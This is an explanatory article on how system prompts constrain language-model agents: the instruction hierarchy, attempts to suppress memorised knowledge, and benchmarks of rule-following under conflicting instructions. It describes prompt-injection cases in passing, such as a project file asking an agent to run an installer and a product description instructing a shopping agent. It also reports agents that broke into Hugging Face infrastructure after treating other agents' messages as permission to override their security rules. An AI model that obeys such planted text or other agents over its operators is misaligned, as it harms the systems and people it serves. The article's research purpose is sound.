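# System prompts as constraints on language-model agents, and their effect on memorised knowledge

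## What is a system prompt, and what counts as relying on memorised knowledge?

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation with a language model to state the model's task and the rules it should follow. The user usually doesn't see it. If a shop's assistant talks only about orders and returns, that is probably because of a few paragraphs of ordinary prose, which the shop can rewrite quickly without changing the model. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trace the system prompt back to a sparsely documented feature of OpenAI's programming interface. Developers now use it to set output formats, personas, content policies and safety rules. In prompts from two public galleries of custom assistants, Mu, Lu and colleagues counted about five checkable rules per prompt. One prompt casts the model as Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's Inner Harbor, who may answer only in quacks and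 descriptions of his own behaviour and must not reveal his secret backstory.

Rules like these often conflict with what the model learned in training. A developer may want answers from one company's handbook when the model was trained on thousands of handbooks, or a forecast of an election from a model whose training data include the result. How far a few lines of text can stop the model from using that knowledge depends on where the text enters the model and where the knowledge is stored.

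### Tokens, weights and the context window

A language model continues text. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to make the model better at predicting text. As a side effect, facts end up in the weights. Memorised knowledge is this knowledge stored in the weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it parametric memory in its tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

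The model's other source is the context window, which is all the text it can take into account while producing a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of technical documentation, likens the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. The system prompt, the conversation so far, tool descriptions, documents and search results all take up room in it. The windows of Anthropic's flagship models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to the company's tutorial.

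The model itself retains nothing between requests. When a user sends a tenth message, the application sends it with the system prompt and the nine earlier exchanges, and the model processes all of it from the beginning.

### Roles and the agent loop

Each message in the context window has a role label. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists four roles for the chat format. System messages hold instructions, personas, tool descriptions and constraints. User messages hold input from outside, assistant messages hold the model's earlier output, and tool messages hold the results of programs run for the model. Models learn in training to rank these roles, with system messages highest. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy.

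Companies use slightly different terms. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition; a reorganised edition followed a year later), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses "system" for messages from OpenAI and "developer" for messages from the app builder. Both come from whoever runs the service and precede the conversation, so "system prompt" covers both here.

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program is necessary because a model can only produce text and cannot act, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026). In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small coding agent called Ark to show how the loop works. Ark's program sends the model the system prompt, the task and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with a line of text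 that names a tool and its input, such as "read_file" and a file path. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the record, and sends everything again. This continues until the model names the action "finish" or the program reaches its limit on rounds. The loop takes 18 lines of code, compared with 33 for Ark's system prompt.

Here is a shorter prompt, invented for illustration, for an agent that answers employees' questions about travel expenses:

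> You help staff with questions about travel expenses. You can call search_policy, which returns passages from the company's travel policy.
>
> Give the section number of the policy with every answer.
>
> Never approve or reject a claim.
>
> Answer only from passages that search_policy has returned.

The line about section numbers is a requirement, since the model must produce something. The line about claims is a prohibition, and the last line is a source instruction, which tells the model what information to use. Ark's real prompt has all three. The model must read every file it is modifying before it returns a patch, must not claim that the patch was applied, and may use only files and directories that tools returned or that already appear in the agent's history. Ark's first prompt was only 13 lines long, and Valente refined it step by step as the agent developed. Valente added the rule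 about reading files because the model was occasionally writing changes to files it had never opened, presumably based on what such files tend to contain.

A source instruction is harder to check than the other rules. Anyone can see whether a reply cites a section number. But if the agent answers that dinner is reimbursable up to 50 euros, the figure may come from the policy or from the many similar policies in the training data, and the reply looks the same either way.

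### What the prompt changes and what it leaves alone

The usual notation for a model's behaviour makes the difficulty exact. Write

p_θ(y | s, x)

for the probability that the model produces the output y, given the system prompt s and the rest of the context x. The subscript θ stands for the weights. Because the model works token by token, this probability is a product with one factor for each of the n tokens in the output:

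p_θ(y | s, x) = p_θ(y₁ | s, x) · p_θ(y₂ | s, x, y₁) · … · p_θ(yₙ | s, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The system prompt s and θ both appear in every factor, so both can affect every word of the reply. Editing the prompt changes s but not θ, so a prompt cannot delete anything the model has memorised. If a developer adds a rule against using a memorised fact and later removes it, the model can use the fact again on the next request. It remains an open question whether the rule can remove the fact's influence on y while the fact is still in θ.

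Deleting knowledge from θ is a separate line of work called unlearning. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2025), a survey of that field, separates methods that aim to remove knowledge, typically by changing the weights, from methods that keep the weights and act on the input, the model's internal states, or the scores used to pick the next token. A system prompt belongs to the second group because it acts on the input. Removal is difficult because nobody can find and erase a fact in a model as one erases a row in a database, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Researchers' "gold standard" is to train a new model from scratch without the offending data, which is often prohibitively expensive, whereas adding a sentence to a prompt costs almost nothing.

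### Recitation, recall and indirect influence

A model can depend on its training in several ways, and a rule that blocks one may leave the others alone.

The most literal kind of memorisation is verbatim, where the model reproduces exact text. Researchers test for it by supplying the beginning of a training document and checking whether the model produces the rest. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes this from factual memorisation, where the model reproduces the content in different words. It tests for factual memorisation by asking about facts that the model has seen only in documents. A model that can recite a sentence stating a fact has memorised the fact, as an earlier survey, *SoK* (2023), notes, though perhaps only as a string of words. But models very often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that states it, so a ban on quoting a book does little to stop a model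 from using facts it learned from that book.

Indirect influence, where a known fact shapes the answer to a different question without appearing in it, is the hardest to see. For example, a model told to pretend it is 2018 may rate a video-conferencing company's prospects unusually highly because its training data covers the pandemic, even if its answer never mentions the pandemic.

A model can also possess a fact without using it. In *ExAnte*, a benchmark for reasoning without knowledge of later events, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat memorisation as a precondition for leakage, not as a failure in itself. When they test a model on a single event, they first ask about it with no restriction and drop the question if the model cannot answer, since it cannot leak a fact it does not know.

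### The model that never learned it

To say that a fact has influenced an answer is to say that the answer would have been different without the fact. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a measurement. For a training text x, they compare how well models predict x when x was in their training data and when it was not:

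mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three collections of text, giving each model a random quarter of the examples. They then compared accuracy on each text between the models that had seen it and those that had not. An old press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that seeing it raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. A formulaic news item about stock options scored only 0.04, because models that had not seen it had still trained on many near-copies. They also define counterfactual influence, which measures how much training on one document changes a model's predictions about another.

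The low score for the stock-options item carries a warning for anyone interested in well-known facts. Leaving out a single document proves nothing when thousands repeat the fact. The comparison needs a model that never met the fact anywhere. Call the fact k, and write θ₋ₖ for the weights that the same training would have produced without any text that carries k. Suppression then means

p_θ(y | s, x) = p_θ₋ₖ(y | s, x)

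The equation means that the model under the rule behaves just as a model that never learned the fact would behave under the same rule. In redirection, the rule changes the output compared with the same prompt without the rule, but the equation does not hold because the fact still affects the output. If the rule leaves the output unchanged and the fact still affects it, the rule has failed. There are degrees between these outcomes, since a rule may bring the model's behaviour only partly into line with that of a model that never learned the fact.

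This use of "suppression" is stricter than usual. Bogen and colleagues apply the word to any method that keeps unwanted content out of a model's outputs, so a filter that deletes a name would qualify, even if the surrounding text still depended on that name.

Almost nobody can afford to train a model without the relevant knowledge, so researchers use substitutes. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use questions that were settled only after a model's training data end, a condition they call true ignorance. They compare the model's forecasts on these questions with its forecasts under simulated ignorance, where a prompt tells it to disregard outcomes that were in its training data. The substitute is imperfect because the two sets contain different questions and one may be harder, a possibility that Li and colleagues check for separately.

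### When will the Tokyo Olympics take place?

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* A prompt tells a model that its knowledge ends in 2018, and the user then asks in which year Tokyo will hold the Olympics. In 2018 the Games were scheduled for 2020, but the pandemic later delayed them to 2021. To answer 2020, the model has to disregard the pandemic, even though the question does not mention it.

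A model with no knowledge of the pandemic would answer 2020. The answer 2021 shows that the model is relying on memorised knowledge, because nothing known in 2018 pointed to that year. An instruction that changes the answer from 2021 to 2020 has clearly had an effect, but calling the fact suppressed may go too far.

A changed answer does not by itself show that the model is answering as a model from 2018 would. The model might drop 2021 but reply 2022, or decline to name a year because large events are uncertain, and a model from 2018 would give neither response. Gao and colleagues offered only two options per question and counted any switch as success, so this case does not show up in their results. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a "soft" measure, which counts changed answers, and a "hard" measure, which counts answers that are right for the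 cutoff date. With one of the paper's prompts, GPT-4o changed its answer on 77% of such questions and gave the right one on 65%.

An answer of 2020 doesn't prove that the model isn't relying on memory, because the definition compares probabilities and one reply is only one draw from them. A model that says 2020 seven times in ten and 2021 otherwise will often pass a single test, though an ignorant model would hardly ever say 2021. A user might also ask how likely the Games are to open on schedule. By 2018, only world wars had ever stopped a Summer Games, so an ignorant model might say 98%, while a model free to use its memory would say zero. If the model under the rule says 80% and cites construction delays and summer heat, the rule has moved its answer most of the way to the ignorant model's, and its explanation contains nothing from after 2018. (The numbers are invented.) But the remaining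 18-point gap could still come from its memory of the pandemic. Li and colleagues call this kind of clean explanation surface compliance, and they judge models by the accuracy of their forecasts instead.

Suppression is defined only by a model's output. If the model in the example answered every possible question as though it didn't know about the pandemic, the fact would count as suppressed, even if traces of it were plainly visible in the model's internal computations.

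### Why anyone wants this

Several groups want prompts that suppress memorised knowledge, and their needs differ. Researchers want fair tests on past data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a conventional statistical model that is trained on share prices up to 2010 and then predicts those from 2010 to 2015. Its score is a fair measure of its predictive ability because the later prices were not in its training data. A language model's training data may well include text about those prices. If a prompt could fully suppress that knowledge, researchers could use decades of history as test material. Partial suppression would not be enough, since even a slight lean towards the known outcome inflates the score.

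A business that supplies its own documents often doesn't need a model free of related memorised knowledge. The travel-expenses agent needs to give the limit in the company's policy, and having memorised other firms' limits does no harm as long as they never replace or influence the answer. It becomes a problem when the policy doesn't cover a question and the model answers from memory.

Developers mostly want agents to follow local rules over habits learned in training. Ark's prompt, for example, tells the model to follow any instructions that come with the workspace. If a project formats its dates in an unusual way, the agent should do the same, even if most of the code in its training data used another format. The project's developers don't mind that the model has memorised the common format, as long as it uses theirs.

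## How does a written rule change what a model does?

The line "Never approve or reject a claim" reaches the travel-expenses agent's model as a few tokens near the start of its input. No part of the surrounding software enforces the line, so it affects the reply only through how the model processes those tokens. A template first marks the line as system text, and attention then carries information from it to the positions where the model generates its reply. The line works only if earlier training taught the model to treat such text as an order.

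### From a line of text to an order

A model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template joins the application's messages and adds special tokens to mark where each one begins and ends and which role it has. These tokens differ between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes, because each family learns its own template in training. Some templates barely mark the system message. The one for Google's Gemma-3-27B has no system role and adds the system text to the user's message, as Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues point out in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026). DeepSeek R1's published template puts system text at the front of the conversation with no token to identify it. Mu and colleagues take this as a sign that following system prompts was not a priority for the model's developers.

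Inside the model, every token position holds a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Attention heads in each layer let a position collect information from earlier positions and add it to its own list, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes. At the latest position T, a head computes

o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_T v_T

Here v_t is the information available at position t, and α_t is the share of attention that position t receives. The shares add up to 1. Because the system prompt comes first, every later position can draw on it, even five hundred words into the model's response. But attention is divided between the system prompt and everything else in the context window. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined a case in which a model followed a user's instruction over a conflicting one in the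 system prompt. Attention was concentrated on the user's text, especially in the later layers. They present this case as representative, but a passage's contribution depends on v_t as well as on its share of attention.

A model learns to follow written rules through instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good replies. After only its first round of training, a model just continues text, and it might well continue "Never approve or reject a claim" with another rule in the same style.

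Following instructions in a system message seems to be a partly separate skill from following them in a user's message. Mu and colleagues took tasks with constraints on format and wording, and placed the constraints either in the system message or at the start of the user's message. GPT-4o met all the constraints on 78% of tasks when they were in the system message and 84% when they were in the user's. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, scored 67% and 78%. A Llama model that they had trained on varied system prompts did better with the constraints in the system message (60%) than in the user's (56%).

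The template and the attention mechanism are established, since anyone can read them in the code of an open model. The effect of training on how often models comply is also well established, but how the weights turn a rule into compliance is mostly inferred.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 open models on 100 questions, with each of 20 system prompts and with none, and compared the activations, the numbers that each layer computes. They counted a layer as altered if its similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona altered half of the layers on average, formatting rules altered 45%, and safety rules altered 7%, hardly more than near-empty prompts did. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from activations, could identify the type of prompt at every layer.

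Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety rules without acting on them deeply. Their choice of questions could also explain the result. They asked ordinary questions about facts, reasoning and creative writing, and a rule about harmful requests shouldn't change the answers to those.

To test cause and effect, the researchers also copied activations from a run without a system prompt into a run with one. In 16 of the 17 models, copying them into the five layers the prompt altered most changed the output more than copying them into the five it altered least. The most altered layers therefore seem to carry the prompt's effect, though the test used only ten coding questions per model and a crude measure, the share of output lines that look like code.

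### Teaching a model whose instruction wins

A model that follows instructions needs a way to choose between instructions that conflict. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 and trained models to follow it. The original order put system messages first, then user messages, then tool results, as Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues recount in *IH-Challenge* (2026). OpenAI later added developer messages just below system messages.

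Guo and colleagues give the policy an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets share at least one reply, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the travel-expenses prompt requires a section number in every answer. If a user asks for a one-sentence answer, some replies satisfy both instructions, and the model should give one of them. If the user asks for no section numbers, no reply satisfies both, so the model should ignore that request. Software can't apply this definition directly because it can't list every reply that satisfies an instruction written in ordinary prose. Developers therefore train models to approximate the definition.

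One approach adds a learned label to every token to identify its source. Without these labels, the model has to track each token's role from the message boundaries in the chat template. Wu and colleagues proposed the method, called instructional segment embeddings, in 2024. When Mu and colleagues tried it on four models, scores usually rose a little and sometimes fell. On a test of rules that users try to break, one model gained 14 points while the other three gained less than two. The method also requires changes to the model's code that make it incompatible with some of the fastest serving software.

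*IH-Challenge*, which OpenAI released in March 2026, uses reinforcement learning without changing the model's architecture. The model writes replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each exercise contains a high-priority instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi", and an empty slot for a lower-priority message. A second model fills the slot with a conflicting message and revises it based on the response of the model being trained, which keeps the conflicts difficult as training goes on. A short Python program grades the final reply. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks themselves easy so that a low grade would nearly always mean the model had followed the wrong instruction.

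A model can do well on exercises about keeping secrets by refusing every request that involves a password, but it will then be useless to anyone with a legitimate question about passwords. Some exercises therefore contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure.

The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted to the model's replies, the score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves roughly one failure in eight. The score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The model did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

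In October 2026, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues found in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that the existing training sets of this kind, from OpenAI and NVIDIA, had no examples in which two goals conflict. They define goals as what a task should accomplish, and constraints as limits on how. To create such examples, they had one language model write text-processing instructions, such as putting a message in capitals or reversing its characters, and had a second model check them. Each example puts one of the 99 resulting instructions in the system message and another in the user message, each to be applied to the other message. In the correct reply, the model applies the system instruction to the user's message and treats the user's instruction as text. A program can compute both the correct reply and the opposite one, which gave them 9,544 pairs.

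Chen and colleagues trained two small models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. They then measured how much of its normal performance each model kept when a conflict appeared. Averaged over four existing benchmarks, this share rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. The benchmarks include tool use, access controls and six languages, but nothing that resembles a request to reverse a system message, so the models probably learned something fairly general about which message to obey. In a few categories they overcorrected and performed better with a conflict than without one.

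### Position, role or label?

Hierarchy training relies on the model recognising where an instruction comes from. A system prompt normally comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy, so it is hard to tell which of these gives it authority. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, October 2026) tests the three separately. AI agents running Claude Opus 5 wrote 1,080 scenarios containing incompatible instructions, such as five different ways to write the field names in a data file. The researchers reviewed the scenarios, kept the wording fixed and varied how each instruction reached the model. Fourteen open models, from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen and from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, produced nearly 1.9 million replies, and code scored them all. The percentages below cover only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

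The order of two conflicting instructions strongly affects which one a model follows, but the effect depends on whether they share a message. When they did, every model followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. The Qwen models therefore usually failed to follow an operator's policy at the very start when a later instruction conflicted with it. Qwen 3 followed the policy in 6% to 17% of conflicts and Qwen 3.5 in 12% to 42%, while the two gpt-oss models followed it in 63% and 76%.

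To isolate the effect of the message role, Laddha and colleagues put the operator's line in either the system message or a user message, under the same heading that identified it as operator policy. (In gpt-oss, the "system" version was a developer message.) On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model did worse with the system role, by 6 to 49 points. The comparison has a flaw, which they acknowledge. The chat templates also put tool descriptions in the system message, so the policy sat beside those descriptions in one version and came after them in the other. The drop disappeared on output-format tasks that offered no tools.

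The clearest sign of a role effect comes from gpt-oss. When the operator's line came last, it won about 88% of conflicts as a developer message and only 54% to 63% as labelled text in a user message. This fits how OpenAI trained these models, which was to rank system, developer and user messages in that order. It doesn't prove that the training is the cause, since gpt-oss also has a different chat format from Qwen. The advantage is also fragile. In a smaller set of tool and file tasks, an operator's line at the start won 15 to 30 percentage points less often in gpt-oss when the instructions were inside longer, realistic text.

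These results also cast doubt on an earlier finding. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared conflicts between a system message and a user message with conflicts between the same two instructions inside one user message. In three of their eight models, including two from the Llama family, an instruction did worse in the system message than as the first line of the user message. They call these models "anti-hierarchy". But moving an instruction into its own message also removes the advantage of being the first line in a shared one, which may explain the result without any bias against system messages.

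### What the model represents about roles

Several researchers have used probes to look for roles inside the model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of how to detect instructions that outsiders plant in a model's input, follows a method Ye and colleagues published earlier that year. It presents each of 700 web documents with different role markers, for example as a system message and as a tool result, and trains a probe to predict the role from the model's activations. Because the text stays the same across roles, the probe can't infer the role from the topic.

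Such a probe shows that information about roles is present, but that information could come from sources other than the tokens around a message. Laddha and colleagues cite work in which role probes classified planted text by the role it resembled. A model may therefore infer who is speaking partly from how the text reads, which would explain why a correct template doesn't guarantee that the model prioritises instructions correctly.

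Balp-Straffon and colleagues used probes on the activations at the last token before the reply to predict whether a model would follow the system message or the user when the two conflicted. In Llama-3.1-8B, which follows the system message in only a tenth of these conflicts, the probe was right 97% of the time. A classifier that knew only which instructions were in conflict and how they were phrased was right 80% of the time, so the activations do add information. This isn't very surprising, because a model that is about to write JSON, a common data format, must represent that fact somewhere.

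They then tried to change the outcome by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations in one layer. On four types of conflict, this raised the share of coherent replies that obeyed the system message from 13% to 53%. Using the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16%, which suggests that a signal that predicts a decision does not necessarily help cause it.

Zeng and colleagues change the v_t terms in attention instead. After the model has read the prompt, their method finds the heads in which the user's conflicting text contributes more to the first word of the reply than the system text does. In those heads, it multiplies the v_t terms of the system text by a factor above 1 and those of the user's text by a factor below 1. On one set of conflicts, this raised the share of replies in which Llama-3.1-70B followed the system instruction from 5% to 92%. Adding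 a sentence to the system prompt that told the model always to follow the constraint gave 32%. The weights did not change, so the model could already follow these instructions, but they had too little influence on the output. The method needs access to the model's internals and must identify which passages conflict.

### A rule as pressure on probabilities

A small calculation shows what it means for a rule to have more or less influence. The numbers are illustrative.

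Suppose that a model with no system prompt starts a bullet list in 90% of its replies to a certain question. The odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. This figure, the log-odds, is convenient because influences on it can be added and subtracted. Now the developer writes "Do not use bullet lists", and the rule lowers the log-odds by 4:

2.2 − 4 = −1.8, and 1 / (1 + e^1.8) ≈ 0.14

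The rule has cut the share of replies containing a list from 90% to 14%. This is a large effect, but one reply in seven still contains a list. The result of the same push depends heavily on how often the model used lists before the rule. If it had used them in half its replies, the share would fall to 2%, but if it had used them in 99%, the share would fall only to 64%.

A developer who runs the model can strengthen the push without retraining. Classifier-free guidance computes the probabilities for the next token twice, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference. In the notation of the previous section, with s for the system prompt and x for the rest of the context, each possible token y gets the score

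log p(y | x) + γ [log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)]

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary model with its prompt. With γ at 1.5, the push of −4 becomes −6, the log-odds fall to −3.8, and the chance of a list drops to about 2%. A larger γ would lower that chance further but never to zero. At 2% per reply, the chance of at least one list in 100 separate replies is still nearly 90%.

Mu and colleagues tested guidance and fine-tuning separately on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They first fine-tuned the model on a broad mix of examples, including GPT-4o's replies to more than 18,000 messages under realistic system prompts. They then used preference training, with GPT-4o's replies as the good examples and weaker replies from a smaller model among the bad ones. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

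| Test | No guidance | Guidance (γ = 1.5) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases from realistic prompts | 51.9 | 54.4 | 47.3 | 66.9 |
| Distracting examples of other tasks | 63.3 | 78.2 | 61.9 | 81.0 |
| Rules that users try to break | 62.3 | 61.8 or 63.5 | 54.9 | 83.2 |
| Guarding an access code | 55.4 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 78.5 |
| Format and wording constraints | 66.6 | 75.5 | 66.2 | 83.8 |

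The unmodified model has different scores in the two comparisons, so each gain is meaningful only relative to the unmodified model's score in the same comparison. The third row has two guidance scores because one version left out the whole system prompt in the second calculation and the other left out only the rules.

Guidance helped most when the model had to keep to its task amid distractions, and hardly at all with rules that users were trying to break. It can only amplify an existing tendency toward the right behaviour. Mu and colleagues similarly suggest that guidance strengthens mechanisms the model already has. Guidance added little to the fine-tuned model, whose score on the distraction test rose only from 81.3% to 82.1%.

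Fine-tuning produced larger and more even gains, but only with both stages. The first stage alone lowered the score on the distraction test from 61.9% to 29.2%. Preference training alone raised that score to 83.3% but lowered the access-code score from 55.5% to 46.9%.

Preference training builds a lasting push of this kind into the weights. Chen and colleagues give the formula for the quantity that it increases, which can be rearranged as

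[log p_θ(y⁺ | x) − log p_θ(y⁻ | x)] − [log p_ref(y⁺ | x) − log p_ref(y⁻ | x)]

Here x is the whole prompt, y⁺ is the good reply, y⁻ is the bad one, and "ref" marks the model before training. The first bracket is the current log-odds of the good reply against the bad one, and the second is their value before training. Training rewards a wider gap between the two brackets, with smaller returns as the gap grows. It makes the bad reply less likely but never impossible.

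### What a check in code does differently

A program that deletes bullet characters from every reply blocks all bullet lists, however likely the model was to write them. Similarly, if the developer of the travel-expenses agent never connects it to the system that approves claims, the agent can't approve one. It can still write "Your claim is approved" to an employee, and the written rule is the main protection against that.

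An example from Chen and colleagues shows how both training and a tool restriction can control an agent. A user asked the agent to analyse a software project, and a file in the project contained a request to run an installer. The original Qwen3.5-9B tried to run it, but the simulated tool blocked the attempt and so prevented any harm. Goal-goal training made such an attempt less likely, and the trained model summarised the project and asked the user before installing anything.

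The difference matters most when a single failure can do serious harm. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents had taken messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

Code can enforce a rule only when it can detect violations. It can check that a spending limit in the agent's answer also appears in the policy passage the agent retrieved, but it can't check whether memorised knowledge affected how the agent read that passage. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on the model's learned tendency to follow instructions about which sources to use.

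## How often do agents follow system-prompt rules when something pulls against them?

Models usually follow a rule when nothing conflicts with it. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models one formatting rule at a time, such as writing in capitals or staying under 50 words, and the models complied between 75% and 91% of the time. When the system message contained one rule and the user's message contained an incompatible one, they followed the system message between 10% and 46% of the time, depending on the model.

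### Conflicts between two instructions

Geng and colleagues combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of opposing rules. They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. A program checked whether each reply followed the system's rule, the user's rule or neither. On short prompts, GPT-4o followed the system's rule in 47% of replies. The share rose to 64% when the system message also told the model to always follow that rule.

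Replies that broke the system's rule didn't always follow the user's. A story in English with a French translation, for example, counted as following neither "only English" nor "only French". GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction in 12% of its replies, and about half of those followed the system's rule while almost none followed the user's. The order of the rules may also have lowered the scores for following the system's rule. That rule always came first, and Laddha and colleagues later found that models often favour the second of two instructions in separate messages.

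*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, with 3,538 examples across nine tasks that include guarding a password and reading tool results. It runs each task in three settings: with everything in one user message, with the same instructions split across several roles, and with an added lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with the main one. GPT-4o scored 92%, 91% and 70%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 92%, 79% and 14%, losing 13 points from the split and another 65 from the conflict. The best open model, Qwen-2 72B, scored 48% under conflict.

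The strictness of an instruction's wording affected compliance more than it should have. On text-generation tasks with conflicting instructions, the models' average score was 51% when only the main instruction was strictly worded, and 10% when only the opposing one was. Telling the models how to rank their messages barely helped, raising Llama's score from 14% to 17%. In most failures, the models followed the wrong message, but in some they combined the two. Claude 3 Sonnet, told to extract verbs in one instruction and to translate the passage into Spanish in another, listed the verbs in Spanish.

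These figures describe the GPT-4o generation and are now out of date, since developers have trained later models on conflicts of this kind. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. When a user opposed the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt's rule 85% of the time on average. They also averaged 85% on formatting rules, where GPT-5.4 reached 98%. Older and smaller models lowered these averages.

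The other conflicts in the benchmark come from tool results that contain instructions, such as a product description with an instruction for a shopping agent to change its reply. Average compliance with the system-prompt rules was 70% in these cases. Models that did well on one kind of conflict usually did well on the other (the correlation was 0.83), but there were exceptions, such as Grok 4.20, which scored 93% in conflicts with users and only 61% in conflicts with tool results. The models were able to do the tasks, since they averaged 97% or more on both sets when there was no conflict.

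When users pushed against a rule, compliance depended heavily on the type of rule. Models kept to limits on topic and opinion 94% of the time. They respected a ban on one particular tool 90% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53% of the time. McCauley and colleagues don't explain the gap. Developers train these models to call tools whenever a task seems to need them, which may make a total ban harder to follow.

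Stricter wording can still help newer models. Models followed plainly worded rules in 78% of direct conflicts, and adding clauses that told them to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93%. A third version also prescribed the refusal the model should give, and the score fell to 85%. To pass, a reply now had to both follow the rule and give that refusal, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often. Indirect requests were slightly harder than direct ones. For instance, if a rule forbids the word "example" and a user asks for "a couple of examples", the model has to notice that an ordinary request leads to a violation.

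### From two levels to twelve

Many agents need more than two ranks of instruction. A coding agent may receive rules from its maker, a company, a project file and another agent, but the chat format may have only one or two roles to hold them all. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2026) therefore wrote each instruction's rank beside it in the text. Their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks with up to twelve levels. If a level-9 instruction is to indent with tabs, a level-7 one is to use four spaces and a level-4 one is to use two, the model should use two spaces, because the lowest number has priority.

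Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%. OpenAI had reported that the earlier GPT-5 scored more than 99% on two-level tests such as attempts to extract a system prompt.

Some of that gap comes from the grading. The result of a two-level test usually depends on a single conflict, whereas a typical coding task contains twelve style instructions, six of which should take precedence. The model passes only if it follows all six and the code works. A model that followed each one 90% of the time, independently, would follow all six in 53% of tasks (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

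But grading is only part of the explanation. The Johns Hopkins team made three versions of the coding tasks with the same number of winning instructions. The first had six levels and no conflicts, the second eight levels and four conflicts, and the third twelve levels and up to eleven conflicts. From the first version to the third, accuracy fell by between 7 and 24 points, depending on the model. Levels, conflicts and losing instructions all increased together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that accuracy falls when models have more instructions to reject, even if they have no more to obey.

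A model can learn a fixed ranking of roles in training. When the ranks are in the prompt, the model has to find the instructions that conflict, compare their numbers and keep track of which ones take priority while it writes. Extra reasoning helps with this, raising GPT-5.4's pass rate on the coding tasks from 16% with reasoning switched off to 61% at the high setting. The comparison is also fragile. In a version where larger numbers take priority, the researchers shifted the numbers slightly without changing their order, and GPT-5.4's result flipped between pass and fail on 16% of tasks, though some of those flips may be ordinary variation between runs.

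### Agents with a written policy

Customer-service tests more closely resemble how companies use system prompts. In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent talks to a simulated customer and must follow a written policy while working on a company's database. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task specifies the customer's history and goal, the records and the rules. τ-bench originally covered an airline and an online shop, and its successor, τ²-bench, added a telecoms company. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides τ²-bench's tasks into those where the agent must refuse a request that violates the policy and those where it must make the correct change.

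An airline needs an agent that applies its refund rules every time, so *τ-bench* introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k. This is the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With six successes in eight runs, pass^4 for that task is C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70, or 21%. The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same eight runs, pass@4 is 100%, because any four of them include a success.

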